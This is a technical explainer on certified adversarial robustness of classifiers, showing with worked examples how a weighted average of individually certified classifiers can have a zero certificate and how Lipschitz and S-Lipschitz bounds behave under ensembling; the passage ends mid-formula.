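# When robust classifiers combine into a non-robust ensemble: zero certificates under aggregation

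## Certificates, ensembles and what a zero certificate means

Two classifiers can each be provably stable at an input, meaning that no change to the input below a known size alters either prediction. Yet their average can switch its prediction under an arbitrarily small change to the same input. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. An ensemble is a classifier that combines several others, called its members. Engineers have long built ensembles because they tend to be more accurate than a single member, and it is natural to expect them to be more stable too.

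Stability became a research subject in 2013, when two groups independently found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can flip the prediction of an otherwise accurate classifier. In photographs, such changes can be invisible. Researchers repeatedly proposed defences that withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against later ones, a pattern that Brau, Piras and colleagues describe in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). Certified defences are meant to end that cycle by returning, with each prediction, a guarantee that no input change below a stated size can alter the prediction.

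### The basic certificate

A classifier gives each class a score between 0 and 1, with the scores for one input summing to 1, and predicts the class with the highest score. The prediction gap is the highest score minus the second highest. A change δ is anything added to the input x. Its size ‖δ‖ depends on the choice of norm, such as the Euclidean length or the largest change to any single pixel.

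*Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, 2023), the central theoretical work on the puzzle, defines a certificate at x as a set of changes Q such that adding any of them to x leaves the predicted class unchanged. The set can have any shape, but it is usually summarized by its certified radius, the radius of the largest ball of changes it covers. The true radius is the distance within which the prediction stays the same, whether or not anyone can prove it. A zero certificate covers no ball of positive radius. The smallest zero certificate is the set {0}, whose only element is no change.

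To prove anything about a whole ball of inputs, one needs a limit on how fast the scores can move. A score has Lipschitz constant L if a change of size d never moves it by more than L × d. Suppose this holds for every class with the same L. Then a change of size d lowers the leading score by at most Ld and raises any rival by at most Ld, so the gap shrinks by at most 2Ld. The leader stays in front as long as 2Ld is smaller than the gap, which gives

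certified radius = gap / (2L).

If the scores are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the gap is 0.6, and with L = 0.1 the radius is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. At a distance of exactly 3, the leading score may have fallen and the runner-up risen to 0.45 each, with the third score unchanged. At any smaller distance, the leader is still ahead. Petrov and colleagues include changes of size exactly 3 in the certificate, although such changes can produce a tie. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, requires a strict inequality instead. The difference matters little unless the gap is zero, in which case the formula of Petrov and colleagues returns {0}.

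If the classes have different constants, the same reasoning applies to each rival separately. We divide the leader's advantage over each rival by the sum of the leader's and that rival's constants, then take the smallest result.

Papers also define L differently, which changes the factor of 2. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), L bounds the Euclidean change in the whole vector of scores rather than the change in each score. The top score then cannot fall at the maximum rate while another score rises at the maximum rate, so the radius is gap / (√2 L). *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that a bound of this kind is the best possible given only the gap and the Lipschitz constant, because some function with that constant reaches a tie at the certified distance. A particular network may be far more stable than that worst case.

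### Randomized smoothing

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the formula, but Brau and colleagues note that this L is usually so large that the resulting radius is tiny. One remedy is to build networks whose layers all have small constants. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a different method that requires no knowledge of the network's internal structure.

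Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new one. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input, asks the base classifier for its prediction, repeats this many times, and returns the class that wins most often. Suppose the winning class comes up with probability at least pA and no other class with probability above pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed prediction then holds for every change of Euclidean length below

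(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Shifting the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the prediction changes if most of the shifted cloud falls in the other class. Among all base classifiers that give the winning class a share pA of the original cloud, the worst is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the shift. For that classifier, the winning class's share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(pA). Because this is the worst case, the prediction is also unchanged within that radius for every other base classifier with the same pA.

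Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples. It picks the winning class from one batch of noisy copies, computes a lower confidence bound on pA from a larger batch, and sets pB to 1 − pA. It abstains if the bound does not exceed one half. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen high probability.

Smoothed classifiers can also be certified through their Lipschitz constant. Petrov and colleagues use the fact that the smoothed scores have Lipschitz constant √(2/(πσ²)) in the Euclidean norm, which is about 1.6 for σ = 0.5. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, gap / (2L) then gives a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.64. Both radii are valid certificates for the same prediction at the same input, so a certified radius depends partly on the method of proof.

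### Robust, certified and correct

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but a stable prediction can be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a deer for a horse by a wide margin, the formula still certifies "horse". Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier both gets right and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues for radius 0.5 was right on 67% of images and had a certified accuracy of 49%, so it classified 18% of images correctly without certifying them at that radius.

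Some definitions of the certified radius include correctness. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) sets the radius to zero for any input that the classifier gets wrong, so a zero may mean that the prediction is stable but incorrect. With ensembles, it helps to keep correctness and stability separate, because two members can predict different classes at the same input and both have certificates, though at most one of them is right.

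The certified radius can differ from the true radius. Brau and colleagues call robustness and certifiability logically independent. A network trained with heavy data augmentation may be hard to fool but have no available proof of robustness, whereas a linear classifier is trivial to certify but may have its boundary right next to the input. A certifier is sound if everything it certifies is robust. A certifier that certifies no input, which Murray calls vacuous, is therefore still sound. Complete methods settle every case, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks, and most practical methods miss some robust predictions.

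A small example from Petrov and colleagues can be used to work out how much a method may miss. Their classifier takes a single number as input and has two piecewise linear outputs. (The outputs do not sum to 1, but this does not affect the arithmetic.) At the input 2 the outputs are 0.9 and 0.7, a gap of 0.2, and the steepest slope anywhere is 1.3. The basic certificate is therefore 0.2 / (2 × 1.3), or about 0.08. But the two outputs rise together and do not meet until the input reaches 3, so the true radius is 1, thirteen times as large.

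A zero certificate can likewise arise because the method has no finite Lipschitz constant L, or because smoothing abstained after too few samples. Even a gap of exactly zero between the top two scores does not prove that the prediction is fragile. If the leading class's score exceeds its rival's by the squared distance from x, the two classes tie at x, but a tie-breaking rule that favours the leader keeps the prediction the same all around x. This example is contrived. Ordinarily the scores cross at a tie, so arbitrarily small steps in some direction change the prediction. Still, showing fragility requires exhibiting such a change, not just failing to prove robustness.

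Soundness also has a practical limit, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round. The risk is small for an honestly trained network. On three ordinarily trained image models, Murray found pairs of inputs that refute a formally verified certifier, but only at distances between roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any distance of interest. A search at the usual radii found no false certificate for any test image. Murray then tampered with the weights of a digit-recognition model to magnify its rounding errors. Of the 9,549 images that the certifier still passed, 24 had a differently classified image within the certified distance.

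### Four ways of combining members

Score averaging gives each member a non-negative weight, with weights summing to 1, and predicts the class with the highest weighted average score. Petrov and colleagues analyse this rule, and the opening puzzle is about it.

Label voting counts the predicted classes, possibly with weights, and does not use the scores. It needs a fixed rule for ties, and *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a tie to the class with the lowest index.

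A cascade tries its members in a fixed order and returns the prediction and certificate of the first one certified at the required radius. If no member is certified at that radius, it returns the last member's prediction without a certificate.

Random selection uses one randomly drawn member for each prediction, so only one network has to run. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) measures the method's robustness by how often an attacker's best single change to the input fools the member drawn, so robustness is a matter of degree.

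The rules can give different predictions for the same members. Suppose three members give classes A and B the scores (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6), all with L = 0.1, so that their certified radii are 4, 1 and 1. Averaging with equal weights gives A a score of 0.57 and predicts A. Voting predicts B by two to one. A cascade that requires radius 2 skips the second and third members, whatever the order, and returns A. Selecting a member uniformly at random returns A a third of the time.

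### Why ensembles looked promising

Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, state the common intuition that an ensemble is harder to attack because an attacker has to fool all its members at once. They also argue that fragile networks often react to irrelevant details of the input, and that these details differ between networks, so some of the reactions should cancel in a well-weighted average and leave a less sensitive classifier.

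*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) quantifies the cancellation for smoothing. Noise in the input makes the margin between two classes fluctuate. If the fluctuations of different members have correlation ζ, averaging k members multiplies the margin's variance by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k. With ten members and a correlation of one half, the variance falls to 55% of a single member's. When the average margin favours the right class, less fluctuation generally means a larger pA and hence a larger radius. This argument concerns an ensemble that averages first and smooths afterwards, and it does not automatically carry over to members that already have their own certificates.

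Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) described a popular belief that a diverse group of models should defend better than a single model for the compute it uses. The idea is still current. In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) propose another ensemble to enlarge certified radii.

There were early reasons for doubt. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a 2017 attack on an ensemble of specialists that needed changes only about 6% larger than an attack on a single model. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that plain ensembles improved certified robustness only marginally. The intuition that an attacker must fool every member also seems to assume that the members agree to begin with. If they are already split, an attacker need not fool all of them, and a small shift may be enough to change the ensemble's prediction.

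Petrov and colleagues had a related suspicion, that robustness might behave like accuracy, which improves a lot when weak classifiers are combined and little when strong ones are. Earlier theory had offered reasons why ensembles help but had not worked out by how much, especially for members that are already robust. They therefore asked whether an ensemble of robust classifiers can be more robust than its members, by how much at most, and under what conditions. They also asked whether it can be less robust, and how large the loss can be. They found that in the worst case the ensemble is not certified against any change to its input.

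## The proof that averaging robust classifiers can leave no certificate

Proposition 4 of Petrov and colleagues describes the worst case. If at least two classifiers in an ensemble predict different classes at an input, some choice of weights makes the two highest scores of the weighted average equal there. The prediction gap is then zero, and the certificate shrinks to {0}. This can happen no matter how robust the members are. The disagreement is necessary because robust members that all predict the same class cannot average to a tie.

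### An example on a line

Suppose the input is a single number x and there are two classes, A and B. Member f1 gives them the scores (0.8 + 0.1x, 0.2 − 0.1x) and member f2 gives them (0.2 + 0.1x, 0.8 − 0.1x), clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Both members have Lipschitz constant L = 0.1.

At x = 0, f1 predicts A by 0.8 to 0.2 and f2 predicts B by the same margin. Each gap is 0.6, so each certified radius is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. These are also the true radii, because f1 changes its prediction at x = −3 and f2 at x = 3.

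For x between −2 and 2, where no score needs clipping, the equal-weight average is (0.5 + 0.1x, 0.5 − 0.1x). The classes tie at x = 0, and the average predicts A just above 0 and B just below it. Whichever class the tie-breaking rule returns at 0, an arbitrarily small step in one direction changes the prediction. The true radius of the average at x = 0 is therefore zero, so no method of proof could certify a positive one.

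Brau and colleagues describe a certificate as a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two highest scores are equal. At the other inputs between −2 and 2, the certificate also equals that distance, because A's advantage over B in the average is 0.2x, which changes at the maximum rate of 2L.

At x = 0.1 the average has scores of 0.51 and 0.49, a gap of 0.02 and a radius of 0.1. At the same input f1 has a radius of 3.1 and f2 has one of 2.9. Further from zero the average recovers:

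| Input x | Radius of f1 | Radius of f2 | Radius of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The average is less robust than both members everywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. If inputs were spread evenly from −3 to 3, where the members disagree, the average would be less robust than both members on half of them. A tenth would have a radius below 0.3, but only x = 0 would have a radius of exactly zero.

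The boundary of the average lies midway between the members' boundaries at −3 and 3. Averaging has a similar effect beyond this example. In *Linear and Order Statistics Combiners for Pattern Classification*, Tumer and Ghosh (1999) showed that averaging classifiers' scores also averages, to a first approximation, the offsets of their boundaries from the ideal one. If the members' errors are unbiased and independent, averaging N members divides both the variance of the offset and the expected error above the unavoidable minimum by N. The averaging of offsets that makes ensembles accurate therefore also moves the boundary into the region where members disagree.

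Suppose the ideal boundary in the example is at 0. Then the average has the correct boundary, while f2 predicts the wrong class at x = 0.1 with a certified radius of 2.9. Some of the robustness lost in averaging was therefore around incorrect predictions.

With weight α on f1 and 1 − α on f2, the boundary lies at x = 3 − 6α, as long as α is between 1/6 and 5/6. So every input from −2 to 2 lies on the boundary for some α. Proposition 4 extends this to any scores and any number of classes.

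### The critical weight

Take two members with positive gaps, of which f1 predicts A and f2 predicts B. Let d1 be f1's score for A minus its score for B, and let d2 be f2's score for B minus its score for A. Both are positive. In the average, A's advantage over B is

αd1 − (1 − α)d2.

This equals −d2 when f2 has all the weight and d1 when f1 has all of it. In between it rises along a straight line and crosses zero once, at

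α* = d2 / (d1 + d2).

Petrov and colleagues give the same expression in terms of the four scores. In the example above, d1 and d2 are both 0.6 at x = 0, so the critical weight is one half. For members with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.65), d1 is 0.8 and d2 is 0.3, so the critical weight is 3/11. At that weight, each class has an average score of exactly 0.5. The more confident member gets the smaller weight because a tie requires weight times advantage to be equal for both members.

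The formula uses only the scores at one input, not a Lipschitz constant or a radius. It is undefined only if d1 and d2 are both zero, in which case A and B tie in each member and therefore in the ensemble at every weight. This cannot happen when the members have positive gaps.

With three or more classes, a tie between A and B does not guarantee a zero certificate, because another class may be ahead of both. Suppose f1 gives classes A, B and C the scores (0.6, 0, 0.4) and f2 gives them (0, 0.6, 0.4). The formula gives each classifier a weight of one half, so the average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The ensemble therefore predicts C with a gap of 0.1, although neither classifier predicts C on its own.

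Petrov and colleagues deal with this by restricting α to a range where only two classes take the lead and applying the two-class argument there. Between α = 1/2 and α = 1, the lead passes from C to A at α = 2/3, where the scores are (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the gap is zero.

Each class's average score, plotted against α, is a straight line. The highest line is B's at the left edge of the graph and A's at the right edge. The highest class can change only where two lines cross at the top, so with any number of classes there is at least one such crossing, and the gap between the top two scores there is zero.

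For more than two members, Petrov and colleagues pick two that disagree and set every other weight to zero. The definition of score averaging permits zero weights, so the proof is complete, but it is a little unsatisfying because an ensemble of ten classifiers, for example, would use only two of them. One might hope that giving the other eight positive weights would prevent the tie.

### Keeping every member in the average

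The derivation in this subsection, which is not part of the published proof, shows that a tie can occur even when all weights are positive.

Let f1 predict A and f2 predict B, and let r be the smaller of their two prediction gaps. Choose a positive number ε below r/(1 + r). Give f1 weight 1 − ε and divide ε equally among the other N − 1 members. Then f1 contributes at least (1 − ε)r to A's advantage over any rival class, and the other members together subtract at most ε, because scores lie between 0 and 1. A's advantage is therefore at least (1 − ε)r − ε, which is positive because ε < r/(1 + r), so the average predicts A. Exchanging the weights of f1 and f2 gives an average that predicts B, for the same reason.

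We now move weight gradually from f1 to f2, keeping every other weight fixed, and track A's score minus the highest score of any other class. This difference changes continuously from positive to negative, so at some point it is zero. At that point A ties with another class for first place, so the gap is zero, and every member still has positive weight. A third class needs no separate treatment because the difference compares A with all other classes at once.

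Take the scores (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) from the example at x = 0 and add a third member with scores (0.6, 0.4). Here r = 0.6, so any ε below 0.375 works. With ε = 0.3, the weights start at (0.70, 0.15, 0.15), where A leads by 0.36, and end at (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), where B leads by 0.30. The tie occurs at (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). The third member scores A higher, but this only means that the tie needs slightly more weight on f2 than on f1.

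The derivation above keeps the input fixed and varies the weights. A familiar argument about single classifiers has the same form but varies the input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, follow a line from an input of one class to an input of another. The prediction has to change somewhere along the line, so every classifier that predicts more than one class has inputs with no robustness. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, likewise observe that any non-degenerate classifier has inputs arbitrarily close to its boundary.

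Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that certifying robustness is futile. Their conclusion is right for a guarantee meant to hold at every input, but it does not apply to a radius reported for a single input.

Every useful classifier has a boundary, and therefore fragile inputs, but an ensemble can be fragile at an input where every member has a large certificate. Leino and colleagues prove that if a single classifier is robust within distance ε at two inputs and predicts different classes there, the inputs are more than 2ε apart, which leaves room for a boundary between them. This separation isn't required when the predictions come from two different classifiers. They can be robust for different classes at the same input, and then a suitable average of them must have its boundary there.

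A zero gap means that the prediction is fragile in some cases but not all. Suppose that only A and B tie for first place at the input, that the scores are differentiable there, and that the gradient of A's advantage over B in the average is not zero. This gradient is the weighted average of the members' corresponding gradients. An arbitrarily small step along it makes the average predict A, and one against it makes the average predict B, so the true radius is zero.

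The exceptions occur only when gradients vanish or cancel exactly, for example when f1 outputs (1, 0) and f2 outputs (0, 1) at every input near x. The two classes then tie in the equal-weight average throughout that neighbourhood, and a fixed tie-breaking rule keeps the prediction constant.

### Fixed weights and near-ties

Proposition 4 lets the weights depend on the input, so it does not imply that a given ensemble with fixed weights loses its certificate at any input that matters. Tumer and Ghosh noted that designers generally assign weights to classifiers rather than to individual inputs, and work on certified ensembles still does this. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* (2020) chooses weights by minimizing a loss over the training set. Sadig and colleagues compute each member's certified accuracy once on a separate validation set, make the weights proportional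 to it, and use the same weights for every input.

When the weights are fixed, two opposed members of a two-class average tie only on inputs where d1/d2 equals (1 − α)/α. With equal weights, they tie where they are equally confident in opposite classes. If the members' certified accuracies were 60% and 50%, the rule of Sadig and colleagues would weight them 6/11 and 5/11, and the averaged scores would tie where the second member's advantage was 1.2 times the first's.

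Such inputs exist whenever the averaged scores vary continuously and the ensemble predicts more than one class. But they ordinarily form a thin surface in input space, and a photograph will almost never lie exactly on it unless someone chose it for that purpose. Petrov and colleagues think the conditions for a zero certificate are probably rare for real classifiers and data.

Smoothing the ensemble after averaging, instead of smoothing each member first, does not necessarily remove the ties. In *Smoothed Weighted Ensembling* the two orders give identical scores, because smoothing a weighted average gives the weighted average of the smoothed members. This holds when smoothing averages scores over noisy copies of the input. It generally fails when smoothing counts the classes predicted for those copies, as in Cohen and colleagues' procedure, so the order can matter there.

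Near-ties are far more common than exact ones, and they do nearly as much damage. For two opposed members and two classes, the gap of the average works out as

|α − α*| × (d1 + d2).

The average's certified radius grows only gradually as the weight moves away from the critical value. If the members with scores (0.9, 0.1) and (0.35, 0.65) both have L = 0.1, their radii are 4 and 1.5. Equal weights are well away from the critical 3/11, yet they give scores of 0.625 and 0.375 and a radius of 1.25, which is less than the weaker member's. Every weight on the first member between 0 and 6/11 gives the average a smaller gap than either member has.

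By the same arithmetic, the equal-weight average of two disagreeing two-class members has a smaller gap than either member unless one member's gap is at least three times the other's. In the table's row for x = 1.5, the radii of 4.5 and 1.5 are exactly in that ratio, so the average only matches the weaker member. The average can therefore do worse than both members without the coincidence of an exact tie, as long as they disagree with roughly similar confidence.

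A near-tie in the scores is weaker evidence of fragility than an exact tie at which the scores cross, because the true radius may still be much larger than the certified one. Petrov and colleagues found ensemble gaps below 0.01 on photographs where every trained member had a gap of at least 0.09. The ensemble's certificate is therefore nearly zero on these photographs, but the gaps alone don't show where its decision boundary lies.

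At very small gaps, rounding in computer arithmetic also makes it hard to tell a tie from a near-tie. Murray points out that rounding can shift a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so a computed score strictly has no Lipschitz constant. The false certificates already described, at distances of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶, arose with 32-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the same search found them at distances from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³. If an averaged ensemble's gap is smaller than its rounding error, the class it returns may likewise depend on rounding, even if the exact scores favour one class.

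## What continuity assumptions rule out and what they do not

Proposition 4 uses only the scores at a single input, so it holds however the scores behave nearby. Continuity matters when we infer robustness from those scores, because it determines whether a positive prediction gap guarantees a positive radius and whether we can compute a lower bound on that radius.

### Scores that jump

Without continuity, a positive gap between the top two scores does not guarantee a positive true radius. Suppose f1 gives classes A and B the scores (0.9, 0.1) at the input x and (0.6, 0.4) at every other input, while f2 gives them (0.2, 0.8) everywhere. Each member predicts the same class everywhere, so both have an infinite true radius at x. Their equal-weight average is (0.55, 0.45) at x and (0.4, 0.6) at every other input. The average predicts A at x, with a gap of 0.1, and B everywhere else, so its true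 radius at x is zero even though no scores tie.

This failure occurs for every weight α on f1 between 3/7 and 3/4, because A's advantage over B in the average is 1.4α − 0.6 at x and 0.8α − 0.6 elsewhere, which is positive at x and negative elsewhere for those weights. It can also occur at every input. Suppose the input is a single real number, and f1 gives (0.9, 0.1) at rational numbers and (0.6, 0.4) at irrational ones. The equal-weight average then predicts A at every rational number and B at every irrational one. Since every interval contains both, the average has a true radius of zero at every input, although neither member ever changes its prediction.

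No trained network behaves like that, but scores that jump are common. A decision tree's scores are constant within regions of the input space and jump at the borders, and rounding adds tiny jumps to any computed score. The predicted class always jumps at a decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that predicts more than one class therefore cannot be Lipschitz in the strict sense, and that people who call a classifier Lipschitz mean that its scores are.

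Izza and Marques-Silva proved, without assuming continuity, that every classifier with more than one prediction has a fragile input. Adding continuity cannot remove the fragile inputs, but it restricts where they can be.

### Continuity and known rates of change

If every member's scores are continuous at x, the averaged ensemble can have a true radius of zero at x only if its top scores are tied there. The averaged scores are also continuous at x. Suppose the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by a positive gap r. Then, in some ball around x, every averaged score differs from its value at x by less than r/2. The leading class therefore stays ahead throughout that ball, and the true radius is positive.

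The ball may be extremely small, though. For example, the scores (0.9 − k|x|, 0.1 + k|x|), clipped to the range from 0 to 1, have a gap of 0.8 at x = 0 for every positive k, but the classes tie at a distance of 0.4/k, which is 0.4 for k = 1 and 0.0004 for k = 1,000. A formula that uses only the gap must give the same radius for all of these classifiers. If we also know that the Lipschitz constant is k, the basic certificate gives 0.8/(2k), which is the exact distance to the tie.

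Lipschitz continuity is the simplest way to limit how much a function can change over a given distance, but not the only one. According to Brau and colleagues, Rudolf Lipschitz first stated his condition in 1864 in a more general form, now called a Hölder condition, in which a change of size d moves the function by at most M × d^h. The argument behind the basic certificate then gives a radius of (gap / (2M))^(1/h). The scores (0.9 − √|x|, 0.1 + √|x|) are infinitely steep at x = 0, so they have no Lipschitz constant there. With M = 1 and h = 1/2, the formula still certifies a radius of 0.4² = 0.16, the distance at which the two scores meet.

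Most networks have a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers has one, except those with attention layers, where the input also affects the weights applied to it. The slope of an attention layer has no upper limit over all possible inputs, but it does over a bounded set, such as images whose pixel values lie in a fixed range, because a continuous gradient cannot grow without limit there. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use the largest gradient norm over such a set as the Lipschitz constant within it.

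Finding a Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful is much harder. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the attention-based design behind most language models) whose certified radii are comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why smoothness does not prevent ties

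Averaging preserves Lipschitz continuity. If two members have constants L1 and L2 and weights α and 1 − α, their average has a constant of at most αL1 + (1 − α)L2, because each member contributes at most its weight times its own constant. This bound is never larger than the larger of L1 and L2. The loss of robustness in Proposition 4 therefore comes entirely from the gap.

Making the members smoother does not prevent a tie, because a Lipschitz constant limits how much scores differ between inputs, and a tie depends on the scores at one input. Béthune and colleagues observe that dividing a network's raw scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness.

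For scores that must sum to 1, we can instead shrink them towards equality. In the earlier example on a line, the members have scores (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) at x = 0. If we shrink every score's distance from 0.5 a hundredfold, these become (0.503, 0.497) and (0.497, 0.503). The members' Lipschitz constants fall from 0.1 to 0.001 and their gaps from 0.6 to 0.006, so each still has a radius of 0.006 / 0.002 = 3. The average still ties at x = 0, so making the members a hundred times smoother leaves the ensemble exactly as fragile as before.

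Halving only f1 leaves its predictions and radius unchanged but reduces its influence on the average. The tie moves from x = 0 to x = 1, where f1 has a radius of 4 and f2 a radius of 2. Petrov and colleagues make the related point that a smoother classifier is likely to have smaller gaps, so a designer cannot improve smoothness and gaps independently.

A Lipschitz constraint also leaves the shape of a boundary almost unrestricted. Béthune and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a function with Lipschitz constant 1 can reproduce the predictions of any two-class classifier. They trained one network with constant 1 to trace the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, an almost fractal curve. Another reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after they replaced the labels with random ones. A Lipschitz constraint therefore cannot keep an ensemble's boundary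 away from a particular input.

### Adding direction: S-Lipschitz continuity

The basic certificate is often smaller than it needs to be, so the zero certificate may be an artefact of a crude bound. Petrov and colleagues developed a finer theory that can test this. A Lipschitz constant gives only the steepest slope of a score. If the "horse" score rises quickly when an image gets brighter and hardly at all when it gets darker, a single constant applies the same steep bound to both changes.

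They replace the constant L with a set S that contains every gradient the score can have. For a change δ, the support function

ρ_S(δ) = the largest value of s·δ over all s in S

is the most that δ can raise the score. To see why, move from x to x + δ in a straight line over one unit of time. At each moment the score changes at a rate s·δ, where s is the gradient at the current point. That rate never exceeds ρ_S(δ), so neither does the total rise. By the same argument in reverse, the score can fall by at most ρ_S(−δ). A function that obeys both limits is S-Lipschitz. Ordinary Lipschitz continuity is the special case in which S is a ball. With the Euclidean norm and a ball of radius L, for example, ρ_S(δ) is L‖δ‖.

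The polar set of S with radius r, written (S)^r, contains every change δ with ρ_S(δ) ≤ r. These changes cannot raise the score by more than r. Each gradient s in S excludes the changes with s·δ > r, which lie on one side of a flat surface, and the polar set is what remains.

Theorem 1 applies this to a classifier. Let A be the predicted class, let r_i be its advantage over a rival class i, and let S_A and S_i contain the gradients of their scores. The rival gains on A at a rate determined by a difference of gradients, s_i − s_A. Write S_i ⊕ −S_A for the set of all such differences. The classifier's prediction is then certified for every change in

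Q = the intersection, over all rivals i, of (S_i ⊕ −S_A)^(r_i).

This is the class-wise certificate. The uniform certificate is simpler and smaller. It equals (S ⊕ −S)^r, where S is a single set that contains the gradients of all classes and r is the prediction gap.

One of Petrov and colleagues' examples is a linear classifier that divides a plane into three equal sectors. At the point (2, 0), the leading score is √3, and the other two are 0 and −√3. Every score has a Euclidean slope of 1, so the basic certificate has a radius of √3/2, or about 0.87, although the nearest boundary is 1 away. Theorem 1 certifies the entire sector, which extends to infinity and includes the ball of radius 1 around the point.

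### Comparing classes at the same input

Theorem 1 is still looser than necessary because it pairs the rival's gradient at one input with the gradient of the leader, A, at another. Theorem 2 takes both gradients at the same input by using S_{i−A}, the set of gradients of rival i's score minus A's score. The resulting class-difference certificate is the intersection of (S_{i−A})^(r_i) over all rivals i.

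*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) had already bounded score differences using Lipschitz constants, and Weng and colleagues gave a simpler proof. If class A's score leads another's by g and the difference changes by at most L per unit of distance, the lead cannot reach zero before a distance of g/L. Petrov and colleagues also took direction into account.

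Their Example 2 shows how much the pairing can matter. It is the classifier described earlier whose outputs at the input 2 are 0.9 and 0.7. The leading output has a slope of 0.1 up to the input 3 and 1.1 beyond it. The rival's slopes are 0.3 and 1.3. Theorem 1 considers all four differences:

- 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- 0.3 − 1.1 = −0.8
- 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2
- 1.3 − 1.1 = 0.2

For an increase δ in the input, the limiting difference is 1.2, so 1.2δ ≤ 0.2 and δ can be at most 0.167. For a decrease, the limiting difference is −0.8, and the input can fall by at most 0.25. The class-wise certificate is therefore [−0.25, 0.167]. But both limiting differences combine a slope from below 3 with one from above it. At any single input, the difference in slopes is 0.2, so Theorem 2 requires only 0.2δ ≤ 0.2, which gives (−∞, 1]. The two outputs meet at the input 3, so apart from the tie at the endpoint, this is exactly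 the set of changes that preserve the prediction.

The same arithmetic gives all six certificates for this example:

| Gradients compared | Lipschitz (size only) | S-Lipschitz (size and direction) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: one bound for all classes | [−0.077, 0.077] | [−0.167, 0.167] |
| Class-wise: one bound per class | [−0.083, 0.083] | [−0.25, 0.167] |
| Class-difference: one bound per pair of classes | [−1, 1] | (−∞, 1] |

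Petrov and colleagues prove that this ordering holds in general. Moving down or right in the table never shrinks a certificate, because each step rules out gradients that the classifier does not have. Neither the class-wise S-Lipschitz certificate nor the class-difference Lipschitz one is always larger. The class-difference Lipschitz certificate is larger here, but in the three-sector example it is only a ball of radius 1, while the class-wise S-Lipschitz certificate is the whole sector.

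They also prove that the uniform S-Lipschitz certificate is the best possible given only S and the gap r. If a change δ lies outside the certificate, S contains two gradients c and c′ with (c − c′)·δ > r. A linear classifier whose leading class has gradient c′ and whose rival class has gradient c can then have gap r at x and change its prediction at x + δ.

Restricting the gradients to a region around x can enlarge a certificate further. *Formal Guarantees* used local constants because steep transitions elsewhere in the input space can inflate a global constant. In Example 2, the slopes between the inputs 1 and 3 are 0.1 and 0.3, so the uniform Lipschitz radius rises from 0.077 to 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A local certificate is valid only inside the region it was computed for, and it requires a proven bound on the gradients there. The practical score that Weng and colleagues propose estimates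 this bound from sampled gradients, so it does not guarantee robustness.

Leino and colleagues show that using a global Lipschitz constant instead of local ones need not, in principle, limit what can be certified. For any finite set of inputs that local constants can certify, some other classifier makes the same predictions on them and can be certified with a global constant. They caution that training may not find that classifier.

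### The certificate of an ensemble

Theorem 3 extends the class-difference certificate to a weighted average. Let A be the class that the ensemble predicts, and let r_i be its advantage over class i in the averaged scores. For two members with weights α1 and α2, the ensemble is certified for every change in

Qg = the intersection, over all rivals i, of (α1 S¹_{i−A} ⊕ α2 S²_{i−A})^(r_i),

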